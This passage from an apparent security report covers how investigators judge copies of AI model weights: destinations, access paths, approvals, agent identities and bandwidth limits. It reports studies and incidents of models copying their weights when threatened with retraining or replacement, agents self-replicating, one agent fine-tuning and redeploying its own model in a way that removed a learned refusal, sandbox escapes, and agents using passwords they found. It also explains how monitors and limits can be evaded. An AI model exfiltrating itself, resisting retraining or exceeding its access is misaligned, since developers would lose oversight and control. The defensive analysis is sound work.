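Completing the whole sequence required a much larger model, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. It reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. As in the Palisade runs with Claude, the model installed a different model rather than itself. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. This forecast extrapolates from a simplified test, and a capable enough model would still have to run at a useful speed on a TV box.

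Copies can also learn from earlier ones. Success rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when new copies received records of what their predecessors had done, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a report on the Anthropic study in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. It runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over and adapts its attack to each machine.

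A person had to start each of these experiments. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents than about models acting on their own. Both cases would leave much the same traces, so an investigator who finds them can tell that an agent may have been involved but not who started it.

### Attempts that nobody ordered

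The evidence on models' propensity to copy their weights is older and depends heavily on the test scenario. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that they would be replaced. That year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues report that it then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The gap suggests that the threat of retraining mattered far more than the opportunity to copy.

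*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested models in a setting closer to ordinary operations. More than half of them tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops programs as needed. An agent that starts extra copies of itself to keep a service running does much the same thing as an autoscaler. The transfer might be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to find out whether a scaling rule or the agent made the decision.

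The capability score for self-replication tracked by the UK's AI Security Institute rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts, according to Air and colleagues. This is reassuring about the models and situations the institute tested, but less so about long-running agents with broad access to a developer's systems, which have many more chances to find a reason to copy something.

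### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent may have an ordinary reason to change its own weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a system in which two instances of an open-weight model loaded the same checkpoint. One instance ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented.

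The application initially scored 0 per cent on a set of test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training or deployment. The agent concluded that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application and every new instance of the agent then ran on weights that the agent had changed.

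No single step stands out as the mistake. Tracing bad answers to the model is competent debugging, fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, and deployment systems exist to release versions that work better. The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, so it didn't have to break into anything. Irregular objects that nobody had separately authorised the lasting change these steps produced together.

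The four signs would have been little help in spotting it. The weights stayed on approved machines, and the agent used access it was supposed to have. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's size unchanged, and a deployment would be expected after a bug report. The checksum and signature checks used for releases would have caught the new weights, unless the agent could also use the signing key. Without such checks, the result is best treated as an unauthorised internal copy, even though the number of copies may not have increased.

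In one of Irregular's experiments, the updated model learned sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the original source. In another, the update removed a refusal the model had learned. Every routine copy made after such a replacement would include these changes, even though it used the correct service identity and went to the correct destination.

The researchers had set up conditions that made this likely. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely to when there was a clear fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they completed the whole update less reliably. The experiment shows that an ordinary repair request can lead to a replacement, but not how often this would happen in a company that keeps maintenance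 and training separate.

A model can also change its weights without a training job that would appear in the logs. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a study in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights directly. The best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The researchers had set the model this task, so the result is evidence about what it can do. No one had independently replicated the result by late November. The same article mentions an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's maths score from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

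### Cases outside tests

As of December 2026, no model is publicly confirmed to have copied its own weights out of its developer's control outside a test. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI agents had already broken out of their test environments and into other systems, as in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but that full escape remained hypothetical. 24 Chasa reported that Anthropic said the same month that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist.

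Developers' own reports contain little to contradict this. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes an incident in which the model exploited real weaknesses and escaped a sandbox. Air and colleagues note that the incident involved no transfer of weights. But developers now have less reason to test for replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally included autonomous replication among the thresholds for stricter safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. If a system card has no result on weight copying, the developer may not have tested for it.

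California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes agents accessing external websites and OpenAI's own research systems, but does not mention any copied weights. No court has yet tested the allegations, and the lawsuit could still reveal new facts.

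Incidents can also go undetected for months. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its agents' work and found three incidents in which cybersecurity evaluations had affected outside parties. The scan missed some transcripts in which the agents also had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

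## Judging the destination and the access path

An investigator responding to a new alert doesn't have time to wait for a search of 481 million transcripts, but usually has a log entry. That is enough to start checking where the weights went and how they were read.

### Where the copy ended up

A transfer log typically gives the destination as a network address or a storage account. The investigator has to turn that into a place with an owner:

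1. Find out which machine or account held the address at the time of the copy. Cloud providers reassign addresses, so the present holder may be someone else.
2. Look up the machine or account in the developer's inventory of approved locations, as the inventory stood before the copy began.
3. Check whether the receiving machine sent the data on, because a cache, gateway or shared disk may be only the first stop.
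4. For the final stop, ask whether the weights are readable there, whether they could run there and whether anyone at the developer would see it.

The answers put destinations in a rough order, from the least to the most dangerous.

| Destination | Are the weights readable there? | Could they run there? | Would anyone see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job's own storage | Yes, by that job | Only after a further copy to chips | Yes, in the job's records |
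| Another system inside the weight boundary | Usually | Often | Yes, if its logs reach the security team |
| An approved region or cloud partner | Yes, unless encryption hides them from the partner | Yes, on the approved machines | Partly, since the partner keeps some of the logs |
| A company machine outside the boundary | Assume so | If it has enough chip memory | Perhaps, through ordinary IT monitoring |
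| An unknown account or outside host | Assume so | Assume so | No |

Whether a model can run on a machine depends mostly on chip memory. The one-trillion-parameter model takes up 0.5 TB at 4 bits, which fits on one server with eight 80 GB chips. At 16 bits it needs at least 25 such chips. An office computer with a large disk could store either version but could not run it at a useful speed. A copy there is less urgent but still needs an explanation, because the weights can then be copied again from a machine that nobody monitors for them. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops, and not letting them become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system".

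The order reflects how much harm a copy could do, not how likely it is to be malicious. Weights on an office machine probably got there because a researcher was in a hurry, and weights in an unknown storage account may be there because someone mistyped an account name. The developer can wipe the office machine but not the unknown account.

Encryption can change which copy is more urgent. An encrypted file on an outside host is less urgent than a readable one on an office machine, provided that the key records show no release of the decryption key to that host.

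An approved location can also be less private than the inventory suggests. The misconfigurations RAND cites include an Amazon storage bucket that exposed 3 TB of sensitive airport data and a case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data. So the investigator has to check who could read the destination at the time, even if it is on the approved list.

When weights are copied to a cloud partner, some of the evidence is in the partner's logs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an account of the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, says that partners must have equivalent security controls, including audit logs, logical separation and an approval process for access to model deployments. RAND's advice is stricter about third-party access. At the third of its five security levels, a developer may store weights with a cloud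 provider, on a network reserved for sensitive data, but no third-party service may have access to them. Serving a model through several clouds is hard to reconcile with that rule unless the hardware hides the weights from the partners.

### The inventory of approved locations

Judging the destination and the access path requires a list of the places that are supposed to hold weights. Each of RAND's security levels is designed to withstand more capable attackers than the one before. At the second level, RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, and calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. It recognises that researchers may have made untracked copies. It applies the same rules to those copies, and says the developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search the network for them.

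The third level, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, allows weights to be stored only in a few centrally managed locations. Training, research and production may each have a copy, but employees cannot simply make another. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones, so the basic advice to centralise is fairly uncontroversial.

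In a separate table of security controls, RAND recommends a centralised inventory of production models, backups in secure locations and network limits on who may transfer weights. An inventory of production models alone is too narrow for judging copies, because it would omit training checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and researchers' informal test copies, which are the copies that most need explaining.

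To be useful in an investigation, an entry should list the exact machine group or storage account and its owner, and specify which model versions may be stored there and whether they may be readable. It should also show who approved the location, when they approved it and when the approval expires.

Nobody can maintain a list of approved destinations by hand when rollout workers are added and removed by the hour. The practical solution is to approve a rule, such as "any machine that the scheduler has assigned to this serving group", and keep a dated record of the machines it covered. Anyone who can add a machine to the group can then make it an approved destination, so permission to register machines needs nearly as much protection as permission to read the weights.

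An outdated inventory causes both false alarms and missed copies. Suppose a developer has 500 serving machines, but its inventory omits 20 that arrived last week and still lists 15 that engineers retired in the spring. Every release produces 20 false alarms. If another team or cloud customer now uses one of the 15 old addresses, a copy sent there raises no alarm. Staff who have dismissed 20 false alarms at every release will probably dismiss a real one too.

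Leaving a source off the inventory is as serious as leaving off a destination. If a researcher's untracked copy sits on a shared disk, someone can copy the weights from there without touching the checkpoint store, and the store's log will contain nothing unusual. A developer therefore has to compare the inventory with its actual storage, looking for unlisted files and for listed locations that no longer exist.

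At RAND's fourth level, the developer would recognise every communication with the protected systems as one of a small set of understood uses, and anything else would raise an alert. Once staff understand the communication that raised the alert, they either add it to the legitimate uses or treat it as a breach. RAND doubts that a developer could do this for all its systems, but the weight stores are a sensible place to begin. The weak point is probably the requirement that staff understand a communication before they approve it. At the end of a long shift, they may be tempted to add the new destination first and find out what it is later, and the inventory would then include places the weights have been sent without anyone checking that the transfer was legitimate.

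Developers can also plant a decoy. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, so that any read of the files triggers an alert. Many of its experts thought decoys were ineffective, but decoys have an advantage here because no routine job needs to read them. A backup rule or a search for stray copies might still read one by accident.

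### How the copy was read

A copy can go to an approved place and still be part of a theft, for example if an intruder is gathering files on an internal server before sending them out. So the investigator also compares the access path with the flow profile. The access path includes which account read the weights, which machine it signed in from, what program it ran, and whether that program read files or a running model's memory.

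Ordinarily, the usual service identity signs in from its usual machines and runs the usual tool. This is good evidence of a routine copy but not conclusive, because somebody who can edit the job's settings can make the same tool send the weights somewhere new. It is therefore worth checking when anyone last changed those settings.

An interactive login means a person or an agent opened a session and gave commands one at a time. Migrations, recovery drills and region launches all involve such sessions, and each should have a plan written before the login. Without that plan, the investigator has to rely on what the person says they were doing.

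A login with a borrowed credential shows the correct account name, but its circumstances are wrong. For instance, the backup service might normally sign in from four backup servers, then one night sign in from a researcher's workstation. RAND treats credential abuse as potentially a complete attack by itself, and cites a case in which intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. Those tokens would have passed a check of the account name. It is more useful to check where the login came from and whether the developer's own identity system has a record of issuing the token.

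Engineers borrow credentials too, usually because their own account lacks a permission they need for a job. RAND prohibits account sharing even at its lowest security level. Besides preventing theft, the ban keeps the logs usable, because people who share an account look the same in them.

Debugging tools can read weights directly from the memory of a running program, so the storage log may show no read. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives full access to the weights and so fails its third-level rules. RAND would replace this access with narrower interfaces. A serving interface, for example, would accept only text and return only the model's output, while researchers who need full access would work on an isolated network. Even an interface that never copies the weights may let someone reassemble them, so RAND wants the security team to review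 every interface.

A crash can copy weights, just as a debugging tool can. Some systems save a failed program's memory to disk so that engineers can find the fault, and the saved file may include hundreds of gigabytes of weights. If the disk is outside the weight boundary, the file is an unauthorised internal copy that no one intended to make. A crash report from the same moment would explain the copy, but the developer still has to delete it.

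Using a general file-transfer program is the least informative departure from the profile, because researchers use these programs every day and the agents in Palisade's replication tests used them too. It is almost no evidence of self-exfiltration unless most people at the company fetch weights through one approved tool.

### Approvals, signed jobs and keys

A legitimate copy should leave records that are hard to produce afterwards. One such record comes from what Anthropic calls "two-party control". An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must authorise the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. The physical key makes the record more trustworthy, because phishing can defeat weaker forms of two-step login. RAND cites a phishing service that does this and reportedly rents for $400 a month.

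The investigator can then check whether the copy was made within the approved period and matched the stated reason. An approval to "debug slow loading in the evaluation cluster" explains a read on a test machine but not a second copy in a storage account. An approval also doesn't show that the employee did only what they had asked to do.

RAND would also require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve every authorised copy of the full weights, with the number of copies fixed in advance. Executives can't approve each rollout worker as it joins, but they could approve a release to 500 instances, and a 501st copy would then need an explanation. RAND would allow at most 20 people to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights at all. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens,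 while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Automated copies need a different kind of record, because nobody is present to approve them. One option is to sign the job:

1. An engineer writes a job definition that names the program, the weights, the destination and the account.
2. A second person reviews it.
3. The build system signs the approved version with a private key.
4. The machine that runs the job verifies the signature first and records it in the log.

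An investigator can then confirm that the job that ran is the one the reviewer saw. RAND's third level requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way around the rule. The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours for code that handles the weights, so an attacker who controls two employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Anthropic requires signed code changes and extra reviews for some changes in the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure.

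A signature is only as trustworthy as the control over who can use the signing key. Attackers have used signing keys stolen from Microsoft to make hundreds of malicious programs look legitimate, according to press reports that RAND cites. If an unexpected job carries a valid signature, the next thing to check is who could use the key that day.

If the weights are encrypted, the key service's log is another record to check. In RAND's fourth-level design, the key never leaves the protected hardware, so an encrypted file copied elsewhere would be useless. The developer would still need an approved way to supply the model to other machines, and that transfer would be the one to monitor.

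When two people approve a copy and a signed job carries it out, the approval should come before the job, the key should be released as the job starts, and the job should specify the destination that received the weights. A mismatch between these records is more informative than a missing record, which may only mean that someone used an exception. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls, and other developers are unlikely to have fewer. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation when the approval names one region and the key went to another.

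The records also have to be protected from whoever made the copy. Otherwise, an administrator's account could be used to make the copy and then erase the evidence. RAND wants logs that systems can add to but nobody can edit, and at the fourth level it would enforce this with hardware.

### When the operator is an AI agent

A weight copy made under an AI agent's identity is no longer alarming by itself, because agents now do much of the engineering at AI companies. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents doing it.

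Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time.

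These are Anthropic's own figures, and the 26 per cent is uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work. Outside checks have not settled the matter. METR's evaluators had a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

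Even if only one in a thousand of the 30,000 agents had a task that involved weights, that would be 30 agents at once, more than the 20 people whom RAND would allow to make copies. The total amount of work has also grown. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Since Claude helps to build and deploy later versions of Claude, an agent may have a good reason to handle its own model's weights.

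Anthropic has a record of what these agents do. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action by agents on that platform before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in total and nearly 700 a day. The count covers all kinds of decisions, so it does not measure the rate of attempted copying. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to humans.

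The monitor helps an investigator mainly because it should have seen the command that started the copy. But the lack of a block is much weaker evidence that the copy was routine than two-party approval, in which a second person has read the reason and agreed to it. The figures also cover only one platform, and an agent running elsewhere may leave a less detailed record.

Approval by a second AI agent may not be an independent check. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes. If one instance of a model writes a copying job and another approves it, the record shows two parties, but both may share the same mistake or inclination. For copies of weights, at least one approver should be a person who did not set the task.

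When the operator is an agent, one question that is still informative is whether its task covered the copy. An instruction to deploy a named version in a new Frankfurt region covers copying that version to Frankfurt. An instruction to make evaluation jobs start faster is less clear, because an agent might reasonably decide to keep a set of weights on a nearer server. In Irregular's experiment, a series of sensible-looking steps led from an ordinary repair request to a replaced model.

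A workable test is whether the person who set the task would have expected a copy in that place if asked beforehand. Their answer after an alarm is less reliable, since few people like to admit that they gave an agent a vague instruction. Vague instructions may also become more common, because work that Claude leads by definition starts from a high-level prompt. Developers can make the test easier to apply by stating in the task which weights the agent may copy, where to and how many times.

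The other question is whether the agent used access that nobody had given it. To find out, the investigator needs to compare the agent's permissions at the start of the task with those it used for the copy. If they differ, someone may have granted the extra permission on request, which is normal and should leave a record of the approval. But the agent may also have used a password it found in a file, changed its own permissions or taken over another machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An agent that uses a password it found has exceeded its authority even if it was completing an assigned deployment, and the next task may be less benign.

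An investigator can tell whether an agent or an engineer acted only if agents have their own identities. When an agent works under an engineer's login, the log shows the engineer in both cases. RAND's rule against shared accounts should also apply to agents, with each agent session given a separate identity linked to the task and the person who set it.

Agents with legitimate access to weights pose the harder problem, because they can misuse that access without any extra permission. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were not designed to stop insiders who already have access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic wrote that exclusion with human employees in mind, but an agent that manages serving machines would be in a similar position. Reviewers then have to judge a copy mostly by the agent's task and the copy's destination.

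### Reading the destination and the path together

The table below is an original synthesis of the advice and cases above, not a published standard, and nobody has tested its verdicts on a real developer's logs. "Accept" means the copy needs no action beyond the usual log entry. "Explain" means its owner has to supply a missing record, ideally the same day. "Contain" means stopping the transfer or isolating the copy and suspending the account before asking questions. "Emergency" means assuming the weights have left the developer's control and calling the incident team at once.

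| Destination | Usual service identity and tool | Person or agent whose approval or task covers the copy | Login, debugging tool or file-transfer program with no approval | Borrowed credential, or access the agent was not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job's own storage | Accept | Accept | Explain | Contain |
| Another system inside the weight boundary | Accept if the job normally copies there, otherwise explain | Accept | Explain | Contain |
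| An approved region or cloud partner | Accept if the account and region match | Accept | Explain, and withhold the keys meanwhile | Contain |
| A company machine outside the boundary | Contain, and look for a faulty rule | Contain, and ask why anyone approved it | Contain | Emergency |
| An unknown account or outside host | Emergency | Emergency until the approvers confirm the destination | Emergency | Emergency |

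Borrowed credentials warrant containment even when the weights went to an approved place, because whoever used the credential can evidently read the weights and may send the next copy somewhere unapproved. A copy to an outside host justifies an emergency response even when the path looks normal, because waiting an hour for an explanation could do far more harm than an unnecessary call to the incident team. The verdict can drop to "contain" if the weights were encrypted and the key service released no keys to that host.

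In the hypothetical log entry from 03:10, a serving team's account copied 2 TB to a machine that the security staff did not recognise. Suppose the machine is a server that the scheduler added to the serving group on Tuesday, and the account signed in from the deployment service's own machines to run a signed job. The copy is then acceptable, and the inventory needs correcting. If the same account had signed in from a sandbox where an agent was fixing a test, the verdict would be "contain", even though the weights had gone to the same server. If the task record then showed that an engineer had told the agent to set up that server and had given it the account, that would explain the copy, but sharing the account would still be a fault.

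## Judging the volume and the timing

The size of a large model is a good reason to expect a copy to be noticed on an office network, but a poor one inside an AI data centre, where the weights are. Some security experts expect size to reveal a copy anywhere. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, made this argument in May 2026 about Palisade's replication tests. In remarks to The Guardian, quoted by Futurism, he compared sending 100 GB through a company network to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain".

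### How 100 GB looks on different networks

O'Reilly imagined an agent that sends another 100 GB each time it breaks into a new machine. His figure is realistic, since one of the models in the Palisade tests took up about 119 GB. In an office, a 100 GB transfer would fill a 1-gigabit connection for more than 13 minutes, and it might come from a machine that normally sends a few gigabytes a day. O'Reilly assumed the company had at least "a medium level of monitoring". With that, someone would probably notice the first copy, and very probably the fifth.

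In an AI data centre, when 1,024 chips train a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip receives more than the same 100 GB in one forward pass. A checkpoint store that takes in 576 TB a day receives 100 GB every 15 seconds.

Better monitoring may not close the gap. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares existing standards with the needs of AI data centres, methods that work in ordinary company IT may be infeasible at the speeds AI requires. The Foundation adds that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. If a security team blocks a legitimate transfer and leaves 10,000 chips idle, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the mistake costs $20,000 an hour, and the staff who made it will hesitate to block another.

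The volume of a transfer across the outer boundary means little until the investigator knows which link carried it and what that link normally carries. A 100 GB transfer to one address has no ordinary explanation on a connection that carries only text answers to users, but a connection to a cloud partner may carry ten times as much whenever the developer releases a model.

The American standards agency NIST already recommends this comparison. Its methods for preventing exfiltration include traffic profile analysis, which is meant to detect "deviations from the volume and types of traffic expected". A flow profile does this for one kind of weight copy at a time. NIST also tells organisations to run exfiltration tests at set intervals. For weights, a developer could send a terabyte of random data over each outbound link and see whether anyone calls to ask about it.

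### How long a copy takes

The minimum time for a transfer is its size divided by the rate of the link. Storage sizes are in bytes and network speeds are in bits per second, so the size has to be multiplied by eight:

time = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

Transferring 1 TB takes 8,000 seconds (2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and 800,000 seconds (9.3 days) at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

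| Rate | 100 GB | 1 TB (8-bit weights) | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 14 TB (full checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 1.9 days | 13 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 19 days | 130 days |

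Real transfers take longer, because other traffic shares the link and each packet carries some addressing data. They can be faster only if several links work in parallel.

The formula can therefore rule out routes. If the 2 TB copy that began at 03:10 finished by 03:13, it averaged about 89 Gbit/s. That is too fast for the 10-gigabit outside line, so the unfamiliar machine must have been on one of the fast internal networks. If the copy took half an hour, it could have used the outside line, and the investigator should check that line's counters first.

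The formula also gives the amount of data that could leave before anyone stops the transfer. If an alarm takes ten minutes to go off and the person on duty takes another twenty to cut the connection, a 10 Gbit/s line can send the whole 1 TB model before then. At 1 Gbit/s, 225 GB gets out, a little under a quarter of the model, and at 10 Mbit/s, 2.25 GB does.

### Limits on outbound data

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2024 that developers limit how much data can leave the servers that run a model, setting the limit high enough for the model's answers to users but too low for its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites his proposal and explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use.

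A fixed limit on outbound data works even if nobody notices an attack, whereas most security measures depend on recognising one. It also applies to an intruder, a dishonest employee and a model alike. For this reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends using outbound limits alongside detectors for weights hidden in a model's answers.

To choose a bandwidth limit, a developer can divide the model's size by the time the security team needs. If 1 TB must take at least a day to leave, the limit is 93 Mbit/s. For a week it is 13 Mbit/s, and for 30 days about 3 Mbit/s. Mandiant reports that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, and making the transfer last that long would require a limit just below 9.3 Mbit/s. Because weights can be compressed, developers should set the volume that raises concern well below the size of the files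 they normally store.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that weights are leaving. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. The announcement doesn't include the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to copy Claude's weights out.

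Anthropic also reports that setting limits improved its detection and response, because staff had to find out which data was leaving the company's internal systems and why. In the early stages, this improvement may be as valuable as the limits themselves. A team that does the same will probably find nightly log exports, test results being sent to an analyst's laptop and perhaps a forgotten backup. Each of these transfers needs an owner and a flow profile, or the new limit will block it.

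Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict limits hurt users. They suggest compressing the answers, since text compresses far better than weights. In their most extreme design, the powerful model sends only yes-or-no answers to a smaller model outside the protected area, and the smaller model writes the reply. In their test, Claude Haiku asked Claude Opus ten questions about each problem. Haiku then corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of its mistakes, depending on the benchmark, on problems that only the larger models had solved at first.

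The upper figure comes from just 12 problems, and much of the improvement seems to come from giving Haiku another chance to think. On 110 school maths problems, Haiku corrected 23 per cent of its mistakes with Opus's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. On competition problems, it did better without Opus. Ten-bit answers are not yet ready to support a commercial service, but ordinary text compression could still make a tighter limit bearable.

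### Weight enclaves and hardware caps

The strictest published outbound limit comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, with budgets of up to $1 billion for a single operation.

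The draft puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network separated from every outside network. Within that network, the systems that need direct access to the weights sit in weight enclaves, which are further isolated and run only approved, signed code. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, and an intruder who controls all the software inside cannot raise that cap.

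Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Anything too large for the cap travels between them on encrypted physical media. This is slower than a fast cable, but a 1 TB drive delivered within a day still averages 93 Mbit/s, and 14 TB delivered in the same time averages 1.3 Gbit/s. A sealed drive that two people sign for also leaves a clearer record than another transfer in a network log.

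All this assumes that the model is much larger than the data that has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer otherwise needs other controls. They suggest keeping the outflow small by, for example, discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out summaries of results instead of the full data. Developers can also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

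The assumption is most plausible for the intended use, a company whose best model mainly does research for the company itself. Suppose internal users receive 10 billion tokens a day. At 4 bytes per token that is 40 GB, so a cap of 100 GB a day would leave them plenty of room while making a 1 TB copy take at least ten days. A service with hundreds of millions of users is a much harder case.

The draft describes a security level that the task force wants companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029, not what developers do now. Some of the hardware features it requires take years to develop. This version contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states largely protect against them too. That is clearly true of a hardware cap, because the same limit applies whoever is sending the data.

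### The conflict with reinforcement learning across sites

The one-facility rule conflicts with the common training practice of running rollout workers in several data centres and sending them new weights every few minutes. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across several locations "may prove infeasible" under their rules.

Even a trainer that sends only delta updates needs an average of 133 Mbit/s if it sends 10 GB every ten minutes. Any bandwidth cap high enough for this traffic would also let a complete 1 TB model through in under 17 hours. With a cap of 10 Mbit/s, a single delta would take 2 hours and 13 minutes to send, and the trainer would produce 13 more in that time.

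Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which sites synchronise their gradients once a day by physical media. A run that now updates every ten minutes would then make one exchange a day instead of 144. Learning might still work with a different algorithm, but a developer racing competitors will not adopt it without strong evidence. RAND thinks developers could build its secure inference centres today with proven technologies, but these do not resolve the conflict either, because they run fixed software and serve models that have finished training.

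A less secure compromise is to treat all the training sites as one protected area, encrypt the links between them and put the outbound limit around the whole group. The limit would then no longer restrict traffic on those links, so they would need their own flow profiles. The SL5 draft does not allow this for weight enclaves, and it lists the security of long-distance connections against state attackers as an open question. Against criminals or a model acting on its own, the compromise looks reasonable if the receiving sites are monitored as closely as the trainer.

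### A fleet that sends a trillion tokens a day

A single company-wide limit gives a large public service very little protection. In a hypothetical but plausible example, a fleet of 4,000 servers sends users one trillion tokens a day, at 4 bytes per token.

1,000,000,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 4 TB per day

The fleet sends out the equivalent of four copies of a 1 TB model every day, just in answers. A company-wide limit would have to be higher than 4 TB to allow for busy days. At 6 TB, it would leave room on an average day for two complete copies of the model. (The true figure could be much higher, because the messages that carry the tokens can be several times as large as the text.)

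Individual servers look completely different.

4 TB / 4,000 servers = 1 GB per server per day

A server that normally sends 1 GB a day averages 93 kilobits per second, which is slower than a household connection of twenty years ago. A limit of 5 GB a day would allow each server five times its normal volume, and sending 1 TB through one server would then take 200 days. The limit should be set in the network equipment, because someone who controls the server could change any limit set on the server itself.

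Baselines should be set at the same level. If a server that usually sends 1 GB a day sends 30 GB, its traffic is 30 times the usual amount, but the fleet's total rises by less than 1 per cent. The table compares an extra 1 TB with normal daily traffic on several links, using examples from this and earlier sections.

| Link | Normal volume per day | Effect of an extra 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Full updates to 16 rollout replicas | 2.4 PB | 0.04% more |
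| Writes to the checkpoint store | 576 TB | 0.2% more |
| All answers from the fleet | 4 TB | 25% more |
| Delta updates to one remote site | 1.4 TB | 69% more |
| Answers from one server | 1 GB | 1,000 times the normal volume |

The direction of traffic is another useful baseline. A serving machine receives a terabyte of weights when it starts and long prompts afterwards, and it sends back comparatively short answers. If it begins to send far more than it receives, it is doing something other than serving. It may be passing weights to a new machine nearby, in which case the scaling planner's record should list the transfer.

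Even with a limit of 5 GB a day on each server, 4,000 servers could together send 20 TB a day. A fault or intrusion that affects the whole fleet might raise every server's volume by an amount too small to notice on any of them. If each sent 5 per cent more than usual, the extra would be only 50 MB a day per server but 200 GB a day for the fleet, or 1 TB after five days.

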